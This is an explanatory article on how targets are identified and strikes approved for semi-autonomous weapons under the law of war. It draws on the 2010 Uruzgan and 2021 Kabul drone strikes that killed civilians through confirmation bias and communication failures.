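# Human supervision and target identification in semi-autonomous lethal weapon systems

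## How targets are identified, attacks approved and both governed by law

A semi-autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, attacks only the targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected. Examples include drones that steer themselves onto a target their operator has marked, and some guided missiles. People who do not operate the weapon do much of the work of choosing whom to attack. Analysts watch video and read reports, lawyers advise, and commanders approve or refuse attacks. Many of them now use decision-support systems, which are software that sorts data or proposes targets. Human supervision is the part these people play in choosing and checking targets and in calling off attacks.

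The central rule of international humanitarian law, or the law of war, is that attackers must tell fighters from civilians before they strike. Soldiers use the term "positive identification" for the judgement, made to a stated level of certainty, that a person or object is a lawful target.

### From first sighting to decision

An invented case illustrates the terms. An armed drone circles over a farming valley where government troops are fighting an insurgent group. At dusk its camera shows a man leaving a walled compound. He puts something long and thin into the back of a pick-up truck, drives two kilometres and starts digging where a culvert carries an irrigation channel under the road. An army patrol will use that road in the morning. The man may be burying a bomb or clearing silt so that water reaches his field.

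The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a public manual, divides the process that follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This means the crew and their headquarters find something, identify it, keep track of it, get approval, attack, and look at the result. Planners usually work through these steps three or four days ahead for a fixed building, but they may have only minutes for a man at a culvert.

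Finding means noticing something that may deserve attention. Commanders decide beforehand where the drone looks and what is worth reporting. Software can do much of the noticing, for instance by flagging a vehicle that stops on an empty road. This step produces only a target nomination, which means that a person or program has put the man forward as a candidate for attack but nobody has approved one. An analyst who sees no reason for interest can move the camera on.

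To identify the man, the crew turn more sensors on him and determine what he is and exactly where he is. A machine can measure his position, match the truck to a known type and combine data from several sensors, but a person has to decide what the digging means. The U.S. Air Force treats positive identification as crucial to having a valid target, so if the crew can't tell what he is, they should stop here or at least keep watching.

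Tracking is the step that machines do best, since software can keep a marker on a moving figure for longer than a tired observer can. A person decides whether the track is still unbroken. If a man identified as a target drives a pick-up into a covered market and a similar one comes out of the other side, the identification does not carry over to whoever is driving the second pick-up. Under the manual, a crew that loses its track may have to identify the target again, and perhaps find him again too.

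Approval is often the longest step. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to bystanders, and check the rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may use force), the law of war and the list of places that nobody may strike. Computers can estimate the blast and search the list. A commander then weighs the results and approves or rejects the attack. The manual advises giving this authority to the command post with the best information, and it allows senior officers to delegate it. Some sensitive targets, however, need approval from someone above the commander of the whole joint force.

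During the attack, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the operator, who must receive and understand it. A machine can time the shot and provide terminal guidance, which is automatic steering over the last stretch of flight. Before launch, the operator can still hold fire if, for example, a child walks up the road. After launch, an operator can steer some munitions away, but others cannot be recalled.

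Assessment takes place after the attack, too late to save the man at the culvert, but it can prevent a second strike. Sensors collect images, software can compare them with earlier ones, and people decide whether to attack again. The manual describes this step as a check on whether the attack had the desired effect, so a crew could record a complete success without ever finding out whether the dead man was laying a bomb.

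In practice these steps overlap, although on paper they are separate and a person oversees each one. An armed drone that spots its own target can locate and identify it almost at once, and approval and attack may follow without lengthy coordination. The U.S. Air Force encourages staff to work on several steps in parallel because fleeting targets leave no time to complete them in turn. People can still stop the process at each step, but they have less time to notice that they should.

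### Object, conduct, status and name

Identifying a target can mean judging what an object is, what a person is doing, whether that person belongs to the enemy's forces, or whether he is a particular individual. These judgements need different evidence.

A camera can often identify an object from features that a sensor measures, such as shape, size, heat and movement. The identification methods in the Air Force manual also tend to rely on what sensors can measure. They include visual recognition, the detection of electronic signals, and friend-or-foe systems, and most of them suit aircraft, ships and vehicles far better than people on foot.

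Even an object that is correctly recognised may not be a lawful target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, addresses this problem. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, but a hotel or a truck becomes a military objective only through its location, its use or the enemy's plans for it, and it may stop being one an hour later. A weapon set to respond to a type of military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one set to respond to utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians.

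Conduct is harder to judge from a drone's video, which can show a man digging but not why, however good the lens. The useful evidence is partly outside the picture. It includes what he puts in the hole, whether farmers in that valley clear their channels at dusk, and whether anyone has overheard talk of an attack on the road. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects him from attack if he steals them for personal gain, but he loses that protection during the theft if he steals them to help the enemy, and the two thefts could look identical from above.

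Surrender is even harder for sensors to recognize, because a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same readings as one who is about to shoulder it and fire. States also disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

Status means membership of a fighting force. In a war between states, status is often shown by a uniform, which a camera can detect. For a war within a state, the ICRC's *Civilian person*, a legal reference entry, defines civilians as everyone outside both the state's armed forces and the organised armed groups. Members of these groups may dress like everybody else, so evidence of their status has to come from intercepted calls, informants, captured papers or a record of taking part in operations.

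Analysts also use "pattern of life", meaning conclusions about who someone is, drawn from watching his movements and contacts over time. If the crew watch the man for a week and see him visit an insurgent commander's house four times, he may be a courier, but he may also be the commander's brother-in-law or the person who repairs his generator. More watching can help, particularly if the man turns up armed at an ambush, but seeing him visit the house again would not show why he goes there.

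The last judgement is whether the person on the screen is a particular named individual, such as a bomb-maker sought by intelligence officers. A clear view of the face might establish this, as might a recognised voice or an informant who knows the man and watches him leave the house. A mobile phone's location is weaker evidence, because someone else may be carrying the phone. A camera high overhead mostly shows a hat and shoulders, so it can seldom identify someone on its own. Once another source has identified the man, though, the camera can keep track of him by following him without a break from a known door.

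Knowing a person's name also does not make it lawful to attack them. The law depends on status and conduct, so a civilian is still a civilian when a crew identifies them correctly. A crew might also mistake one insurgent fighter for another and still attack a lawful target.

Software can contribute to each of these judgements, but it brings automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists such over-reliance among the risks of decision-support systems, along with the unreliability of the systems themselves. In the valley, a program might mark the digging man as a probable bomb-layer before any analyst has looked at him. The analyst then watches the same ambiguous video already knowing the program's answer. Telling people to be careful may do little if they have no time for a second look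 and no evidence beyond what the program had.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion concerns three classes of weapon, popularly distinguished by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The definitions below follow the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive that also sets rules for approving such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these definitions to the three phrases.

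| Class | Shorthand | What happens after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | The weapon attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected |
| Operator-supervised | On the loop | The weapon selects and attacks targets; an operator can watch and stop it before unacceptable harm occurs |
| Autonomous | Out of the loop | The weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention |

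The shorthand simplifies the directive, which treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. Countries have not yet agreed on a definition, although negotiators at the United Nations have a draft.

The classes of weapon autonomy differ in who selects the target. The Congressional Research Service notes that they depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is, so a highly automated weapon can still count as semi-autonomous. Under the Department of Defense definition, software may detect, track and identify a potential target, bring it to the operator's attention, choose when to fire and guide the missile, as long as the operator decides whether to select that target. The operator must select specific targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. If the operator specifies only a type, such as "any tank of this model", the weapon is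 choosing its own targets.

The definition contains no test of how well the operator checked the target. One operator might watch a man for three days, ask for a second sensor and telephone someone who knows the area. Another might see a red box on a screen and press "accept" after ten seconds. Both have selected a target, so both weapons are semi-autonomous, although other rules, including the law described below, may condemn the second operator. The phrase "a human in the loop" likewise describes only a person's place in the process. Judging whether that person supervised effectively requires knowing what he could see, how long he had and whether he could realistically have refused.

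The labels also do not rank weapons by the danger they pose to civilians. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and operators supervise almost all of these weapons as they run. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons, are the exception. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles far out at sea probably threatens fewer bystanders than a missile that a person fires after only glancing at the target.

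An operator "on the loop" has a stop button, but he can use it only if he notices an error, understands it and reacts before the weapon strikes. The ICRC warns that some systems may act too fast for that.

Decision-support systems fall outside all three classes when they only advise, so the ICRC leaves them out of its analysis of autonomous weapons. The program that proposed the digging man as a target is therefore not legally a weapon, even if the operator accepts every proposal.

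### The law of targeting

The main written rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty published by the ICRC that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It deals chiefly with wars between states, but customary law applies many of the same rules to civil wars like the one in the invented valley. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

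Civilians keep their protection under Article 51 "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Whether soldiers may attack the man at the culvert therefore depends on his conduct and status. If he is a civilian laying a bomb, they may attack him while he does it, but he regains his protection once he stops taking part. If he is a member of the insurgent group's fighting force, he is not a civilian, and they may attack him even when he is doing nothing hostile, unless he has surrendered or is helpless from wounds or sickness.

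The treaty does not define "direct part". The ICRC's guidance proposes three elements, all of which must be present, and Every Casualty Counts' *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains them in plain terms. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or protected people or property. It must cause that harm directly, in one step, for example as part of a specific coordinated operation. And it must be designed to support one side to the detriment of the other. Burying a bomb under tomorrow's patrol route would qualify, but storing explosives for an attack that nobody has planned yet probably would not, and the person storing them would remain a civilian, though the police could make an arrest.

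Some military lawyers find the ICRC's approach too restrictive. Krebsbach (2017) argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* that it gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and counts too narrow a range of acts as direct participation. An army that includes storing explosives will treat as lawful targets some people whom the ICRC considers protected civilians, and better cameras would not resolve that disagreement.

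Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, and some doubt remains in nearly every identification from the air, so armed forces have to decide how much certainty to demand. The presumption does put the burden on the attacker. The crew need grounds for thinking a person is a fighter, and a lack of proof that he is a civilian is not enough.

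Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers can expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose the man really is burying a bomb, and a bus has stopped beside him to let passengers off. The commander must weigh the likely deaths on the bus against the value of stopping him now, given that engineers might clear the culvert before morning instead. The attack is judged on what could be expected at the time of the decision, so an unforeseeable death does not make it unlawful, and a reckless attack is not excused because the passengers happen to survive. A computer can estimate how far the fragments will fly, but there is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, so someone still has to decide what is excessive.

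Article 57 turns these principles into duties, which lawyers call precautions in attack, for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Article 36 requires states to review the legality of new weapons before adopting them.

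Compliance with Article 57 depends heavily on the meaning of "feasible", which the ICRC explains as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The standard therefore does not require certainty or every imaginable check. If the man were aiming a rocket at soldiers a hundred metres away, only a few seconds of looking might be feasible. At the culvert, the patrol leaves in the morning and the drone can stay for hours, so it is feasible to wait, bring in another sensor and ask someone who knows the local farms. A commander who skips these steps because the picture looks convincing has probably not done what Article 57 requires.

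Feasibility also bears on the choice of weapon. The ICRC argues that attackers cannot excuse a missing precaution by citing the limits of the weapon they chose. If they could have used one that allowed a person to intervene before the strike, the law may have required them to use it. This matters most for the duty to cancel an attack. A crew that sees children on the road after launching a missile that nobody can redirect cannot cancel the strike, so before launch it must allow for the chance that civilians will appear.

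The people responsible for a semi-autonomous weapon can apply all these rules to a specific person in a specific place, but those responsible for an autonomous weapon cannot, because they do not know who or what will trigger the strike. The ICRC concludes that they must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and period in which it is active. It doubts that anyone can do this reliably when the targets are people, because their status can change within seconds. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

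Some lawyers reply that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not say that a human must carry it out, so a future machine might do it as well or better. The two positions partly overlap, since the ICRC accepts that machines may perform technical tasks within an attack, but it rejects leaving the judgement of lawfulness to them. The treaty's wording favours the ICRC because its duties fall on those who plan or decide on an attack, and at present only people can be held responsible for breaching them.

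The United States signed Additional Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind American forces. Customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains many of the same rules. The ICRC lists customary counterparts to the rules on distinction, direct participation, proportionality and the duties to verify targets and cancel attacks. The customary rule for cases of doubt about whether a person is a civilian is less similar to the Protocol's. The ICRC describes it as requiring attackers to assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, and attributes the outright presumption of civilian status to the Protocol.

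## The 2010 Uruzgan strike and the work of a drone crew

On 21 February 2010 two US Army helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan, and killed up to 23 civilians. Before the helicopters arrived, a crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for more than three and a half hours with a Predator, a remotely piloted drone, while analysts in Florida and officers in Afghanistan watched its video. They still mistook shopkeepers, students and families for Taliban fighters.

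An unusual amount of the record is public. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US Army, and his file runs to more than 2,000 pages. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official transcript of what the crew said to one another and over the radio. The geographer Derek Gregory used McHale's file to reconstruct the night in a long essay on his blog, Geographical Imaginations, the first part of which is *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

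### Who watched, who spoke and who decided

Twelve US Special Forces soldiers and about fifty Afghan police and troops landed near the village of Khod just before 3 a.m. to look for a bomb factory. Their captain, the ground force commander, had the authority to order an airstrike, but he depended on people in several other places.

| People | Place | Job | Saw the drone's video? | Route to the ground commander |
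|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Nevada | Flew the drone, led its crew and spoke for it by radio | Yes | Radio to the air controller |
| Sensor operator | Nevada | Aimed the cameras and the targeting laser | Yes | Through the pilot |
| Mission intelligence coordinator | Nevada | Exchanged text messages with analysts and headquarters | Yes | Through the pilot |
| Video analysts ("screeners") | Florida | Identified people and objects in the video | Yes | Text to the coordinator, then through the pilot |
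| Air controller | Khod | Relayed information between the aircraft and the commander | No | Direct |
| Helicopter crews | On call, then overhead | Fired on the vehicles | No | Radio to the air controller |
| Special Forces operations centre | Kandahar | Supported and oversaw the commander | Yes | Satellite phone or radio |

A safety observer joined the Nevada crew shortly before the strike to advise on the rules and check the firing procedure. According to the Los Angeles Times (2011), McHale learned while questioning the lead analyst in Florida that she was a civilian employee of SAIC, a contractor. She could type messages to the crew's coordinator and to Kandahar, but couldn't speak to anyone at Khod or hear what the pilot told them.

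The ground commander couldn't see the drone's video. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), he had left the portable video receiver behind, partly because he expected analysts with big screens to see more than he could. The crew in Nevada didn't know he had no video, so they didn't realize how heavily he relied on their choice of words.

Even those who had the video had a limited view. The safety observer compared it to looking through a soda straw. In the dark, the infrared camera showed people as warm shapes, and the sensor operator mostly kept it on the leading pickup, whose passengers were all men. The women and children were in the other two vehicles. A car's grille and windows were much easier to make out than its passengers, so the crew spent a good part of the night debating whether one of those two was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford.

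### From a possible rifle to heavy weapons

The Taliban knew troops had landed, and an interpreter at Khod heard radio calls for fighters to gather. Shortly before 5 a.m. the crew of an AC-130, a heavily armed aircraft protecting the troops, went to investigate flashing headlights and found vehicles five or six kilometres to the north. The air controller at once called them "bad", although nobody had traced the radio calls to them. At 05:12, three minutes after the Predator pilot reported seeing the first vehicle, the controller said that all the vehicles and everyone with them needed to be destroyed, so the drone crew began work after the controller had already judged the vehicles hostile.

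He still needed positive identification, and he asked the crew to look for mortars. The sensor operator said "possible mortars" over the intercom. The pilot was more careful on the radio, saying that people were carrying objects he could not identify. A little later, the pilot wondered whether he was seeing a rifle, and the sensor operator thought it might be a warm patch where a man had been sitting.

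At 05:34 both of them thought they saw a man with a rifle, the analysts reported a possible weapon, and the pilot passed on a "possible rifle". Two minutes later an officer in Kandahar logged a report from the ground commander that the drone's video gave positive identification of 43 to 55 people, in two groups, carrying weapons. A reader could not have told from that log that the latest sighting was of one man with a possible rifle.

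The alarm grew in a similar way as the request for helicopters was passed on. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the commander asked for them as a precaution, using an informal Special Forces term for bringing up aircraft before any fighting starts. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it had become a call for "troops in contact", meaning soldiers exchanging fire. After take-off, the lieutenant leading the two helicopters radioed that he was responding to reports of two or three trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban. Nobody had seen a heavy weapon on the vehicles. The only earlier log entry that mentioned heavy weapons was about fighters coming from the south, and it was made before anyone had spotted the vehicles in the north.

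McHale found that observers had positively identified three weapons in the whole period, and these may have been one weapon seen three times. The pilot first told him of about 200 sightings of long cylindrical objects, then estimated 30 weapons, then conceded that the analysts had made one or two definite calls. Holder reports in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* that assessments of the scene after the strike found that the passengers had carried no weapons. Even three rifles would have been poor evidence, because many Afghan civilians own one.

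At 07:40 the controller radioed that the commander had established positive identification, based on the weapons, the make-up of the group and the intercepted calls. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed newspaper reconstruction, the pilot replied, "We are with you." Most of those involved had come to treat positive identification as counting enough weapons, when it required determining whether these people were lawful targets.

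### From children to one adolescent

The analysts typed at 05:36 that they could see at least one child near an SUV, and at 05:38 they reported two. The messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them out to McHale, did not contain the word "possible". The sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to identify children but slow to identify a rifle, and asked why they hadn't said "possible child". He then radioed the sighting to the controller as two possible children. He added this qualifier within minutes of the log entry that had removed one from the evidence of weapons.

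Shortly afterwards the crew saw what looked like a scuffle in the back of the pickup. The pilot reported possible human shields without asking the analysts, who had just described a man helping a child into the SUV.

Two hours later the pilot passed on a new count of 21 "military-age males", no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator answered for the analysts, suggesting an age of about 12, and the pilot radioed "early teens". The analysts agreed and then cut their own count to one adolescent. The text messages survive only in fragments, so it is hard to tell whether the analysts had seen a better image or had deferred to the crew. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

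The ground commander received a weakened version of this information and discounted it. He told McHale that some of the Afghan fighters working with him were as young as 12. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer in Kandahar, reasoned instead that if analysts could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young. The vehicles were carrying as many as four children under six.

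### From leaving to flanking

At first the vehicles drove roughly south, towards Khod. Just before 07:00 two fighter jets that the commander had not wanted roared overhead, and the vehicles turned west. The controller thought the people in them were either trying to attack from the side ("flanking") or avoiding contact.

The lead analyst had followed the route on a digital map and reached a firmer view. At 07:10 she wrote to the coordinator that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area". He answered that they might be flanking and that it was too soon to tell. She wrote back that they were too far from the American troops to be flanking, and he replied that the jets had spooked them earlier. Nobody passed her assessment to the controller. She didn't know that, and she and her team were astonished when the first vehicle exploded.

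The pilot later defended flanking as the "most conservative call" because it kept the troops safe. One of McHale's investigators, a former brigade commander, had always understood a conservative call to mean holding fire. At about 07:19 the coordinator suggested over the intercom that the men might have called off their attack, but didn't mention that the analyst thought they were leaving. The pilot asked whether the road was turning south, the coordinator agreed, and the pilot radioed that the vehicles were "trending to the south". Three minutes later he admitted to his crew that he really didn't know where the vehicles were going.

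By this stage the crew treated almost anything the travellers did as evidence against them. Most of the travellers were Hazaras, a minority long persecuted by the Taliban, and they posted lookouts out of fear of the Taliban. The crew took the lookouts as a sign of a military force. When they saw no rifles, they assumed the men had hidden them under their clothes, and when the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, they expected an attack. When McHale's team asked the controller what the convoy could have done to avoid attack, he said it could have "travelled north". The pilot told McHale that the men moved "tactically", unlike "normal civilians", which in effect reversed the legal presumption of civilian status.

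### The order to fire

Officers in Kandahar also knew that the vehicles were moving away. During the night, a captain who had been in the post for three weeks had watched the video while the centre's three more senior officers slept, and had not woken anyone. His replacement arrived at 07:35 and fetched Cowan, who advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike. A soldier measured the distance to Khod as 12.8 kilometres. The officers agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them and question the passengers, ideally without firing.

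They did not tell the ground commander. To reach him they would probably have had to text the drone crew, have the pilot radio the controller, and wait for the commander to switch on his satellite phone. Meanwhile, the commander had heard more Taliban radio traffic and reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an approaching attack. He concluded that the vehicles were about to finish encircling his men. He says he warned Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he would clear the helicopters to fire. McHale's team found no record of the warning, and the officer on duty insisted that he would have stopped the attack if he had received it.

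The helicopters fired at 08:46. Estimates put the vehicles 11 to 21 kilometres from Khod at the time, well beyond the five or six kilometres at which the Americans had first seen them. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children.

### The dead and the two investigations

Sources still disagree about the number of dead. The Week gives a US count of 15 or 16 men and a count by village elders of 23 dead, including two boys aged three and four. Holder also gives 16 as the military investigators' upper figure, and notes that most press reports at the time said 27 and some estimates reached 33. The official statement, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives up to 23 killed and 12 injured. The Army also paid compensation for 23 deaths, so that figure has the best support, although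 the payments don't prove it.

McHale named four causes: ineffective command posts, the actions of the Predator crew, the ground commander's decision to attack, and ill-defined terminology. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), he also faulted the two command posts for waiting 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties. In his view, the attack fell within the rules of engagement but violated the intent of a directive from General Stanley McChrystal, the US and NATO commander, to reduce civilian deaths. In *Compliance trap*, Holder (2022) uses the strike to question the assumption that better compliance with the law is enough to protect civilians.

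McChrystal reprimanded four officers, some of them battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones, but nobody faced a court-martial. McChrystal also ordered more demanding training before deployment, standard terminology, a mobile team to train command posts, and retraining in how to report civilian casualties. McHale wanted to ban the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility. McChrystal agreed, but the journalist Nick Turse found the term still in use in 2013.

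As an Army investigator, McHale could not recommend discipline for the Air Force crew, so Brigadier General Robert Otto of the Air Force led a second inquiry. Otto thought McHale had overstated the crew's importance. He argued that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting positions and leaving the commander to decide whether the vehicles were flanking. That defence is weak on the most important point, because the commander made his decision without the analyst's contrary assessment.

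### Bad conduct or a bad system

Strong evidence supports McHale's conclusion that the crew's desire to use force skewed their reports. One of his investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target, and 13 where they modified the analysts' assessments to match. They called the convoy a "sweet target" and talked eagerly about shooting survivors as they fled. Their squadron commander replied that the grumbling stayed on the intercom and never affected the radio calls, but the "possible" children and the missing message about evasion show that it affected what the crew reported.

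The drone crew did not start the error. The squadron commander was right that the air controller had been leaning towards an attack before the crew had seen much. People outside the crew made similar mistakes. Colonel Gus Benton, the Special Forces commander at Bagram, telephoned Kandahar at 08:20 to press for a strike because he believed the vehicles were closing in on Khod. He had not looked at a map, and he had missed the direction marker in the corner of the video. The lead analyst challenged the crew about the route but shared their suspicion of the dawn prayer, because she had been taught in training that fighters pray before an attack.

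The published record probably makes the crew look more central than they were. Holder points out that the transcript contains everything the crew said and heard, but only the controller's remarks that reached them by radio, and none of the many conversations elsewhere. The released file also lacks the drone's video and any interview with the sensor operators.

It is harder to establish whether the system rewarded finding a threat. No document shows anyone earning credit for a confirmed target, and McChrystal had ordered restraint, which the ground commander showed for hours. The lead analyst had a commercial reason for caution, since any Air Force complaint about a wrong call would go to her employer. The pressure to find a threat came more from fear. The crew could hear the controller's worry about an attack but nothing from the people in the vehicles. Missing a Taliban convoy could have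 led to the deaths of soldiers they were talking to, so reporting a threat felt like the safe choice.

There is better evidence that the system failed to pass doubts on to the ground commander, who gave the order. The analyst in Florida and the officers in Kandahar separately concluded that the vehicles were leaving, but neither conclusion reached him. A more honest crew would have passed on the analyst's conclusion, but not the officers'. Had he known the vehicles were driving away from him, he might still have attacked because of what he was hearing on the radio, but he would have had to explain why.

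Similar problems appeared in later strikes. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that a mission that killed American troops in Helmand also relied on people at four separate sites. The official *Fact sheet investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afg* (2021) lists confirmation bias and communication breakdowns among the errors that led to a strike in Kabul. The measures announced in May 2010 covered training, vocabulary and command posts, but did not include a direct line from the video analysts to the commander on the ground.

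## The 2021 Kabul strike and the standard of certainty

On 29 August 2021, two days before the deadline for American troops to leave Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group, but the officers behind the strike believed he was about to bomb the airport for ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. They had followed him for eight hours, more than twice as long as the crew at Uruzgan had followed the three vehicles there.

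US officers had good reason to fear an attack, because three days earlier an ISIS-K suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at an airport gate. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, gave the fullest official account of what followed at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). He said that in the 36 hours before the strike, officers received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of which contradicted others. A white Corolla came up repeatedly, but that narrowed the search very little. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan.

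### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Intelligence also pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using, and as many as six Reaper drones watched it on the morning of the 29th. When Ahmadi's car stopped there, a strike cell in Qatar (the team running the attack) began following it. The times below are McKenzie's, and the innocent explanations come mostly from Just Security and from NPR's *Reports* (2021), a summary of two newspaper investigations.

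| Time | What the drones showed | How the strike cell understood it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men get out at the compound and receive a bag | A handover at an ISIS-K site, with a bag like the one used in the airport bombing | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop bag from his boss |
| 9:35 | The car reaches a second compound and three men go in | Another stop by a suspect; nobody in the cell knew what the building was | They had arrived at the aid group's office |
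| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs | A match for a report, received at about that time, of an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies | They were unloading a car at Ahmadi's workplace |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Back at the second compound, men load the car | Explosives | A guard was helping Ahmadi load water for his home, where the supply was unreliable |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches it | A bomb within minutes of its target, and an accomplice | Ahmadi had come home, and the man was his cousin |

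The first row mattered most, because the later acts looked sinister only to people who already suspected the driver. McKenzie maintained that the first compound definitely had links to ISIS-K, since fighters launched rockets from it less than a day later. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the later review, was less sure. He defends the intelligence itself in Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, but says the strike cell went wrong in linking it to "that house, and that car". The US military never found the Corolla described in the reports.

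### The last two minutes

The missile struck at 4:53, two minutes after Ahmadi got home. The strike cell had chosen that moment partly to protect bystanders, since the car was standing still, and it used a single Hellfire missile set to explode inside the vehicle. The cell reported two men at the scene, one in the car and one beside it, but much of a family was there. CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists the dead by name, including three of Ahmadi's children, aged 10, 16 and 20, and five children aged seven or younger.

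Said's team found a child in the drone video about two minutes before launch, roughly when the car pulled in. According to Stars and Stripes, he told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for one. That is a fair warning against hindsight, but it also suggests that nobody was assigned to look for children. Just Security adds two details that are harder to excuse. Said later acknowledged that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before launch. CIA analysts, who were not sitting with the strike cell, reportedly had indications that children were present but could not warn it in time.

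The officers interpreted the explosion according to the same belief that had led them to fire. The fireball was larger than a Hellfire should produce, which seemed to prove the cell right, and Central Command announced "significant secondary explosions" from a substantial amount of explosives in the car. Reporters who visited the courtyard found no collapsed walls or destroyed plants, and outside experts attributed most of the damage to the missile. Central Command eventually concluded that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause of the fireball.

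Early in 2023, after a freedom of information request by the New York Times, Central Command released 66 partly redacted pages of files from its investigation of the strike. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, six of nine witnesses said they had learned in the immediate aftermath that the strike might have killed civilians. One said this was about 20 minutes after the strike. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead.

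The military's public statements were milder. Central Command said on the day of the strike that it was assessing the possibility of civilian casualties but had "no indications" of any. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times had identified Ahmadi.

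### Said's review

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a second investigation and gave it to Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had no direct connection to operations in Afghanistan. Over 45 days his team reconstructed the strike from the video, intelligence and communications available to the strike cell. They interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had been directly involved. The report is classified, so the public has only a short Defense Department fact sheet and what Said told reporters on 3 November 2021.

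Said concluded that those involved had believed the car was an imminent threat. He blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication failures. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* quotes him describing the result as an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes, without considering other explanations. McKenzie said that officers in this position "begin to build probabilities" over the course of a day, which can mislead them. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent chance that they have the right Corolla, then see five separate acts, each of which they consider twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. The chance rises to 78 per cent. But if an aid worker is just as likely as a bomber to carry a bag, load jugs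 and drive home, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many such acts they see. Watching for longer helps only if someone considers how often innocent people do the same things.

Communication failed in Kabul much as it had at Uruzgan, where analysts could only type their doubts. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that support teams away from the strike cell could add context only through a secure chat system. Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. Official accounts differ on who approved it. McKenzie said the commander of the strike cell had the authority, while Janes, citing Said, names General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport.

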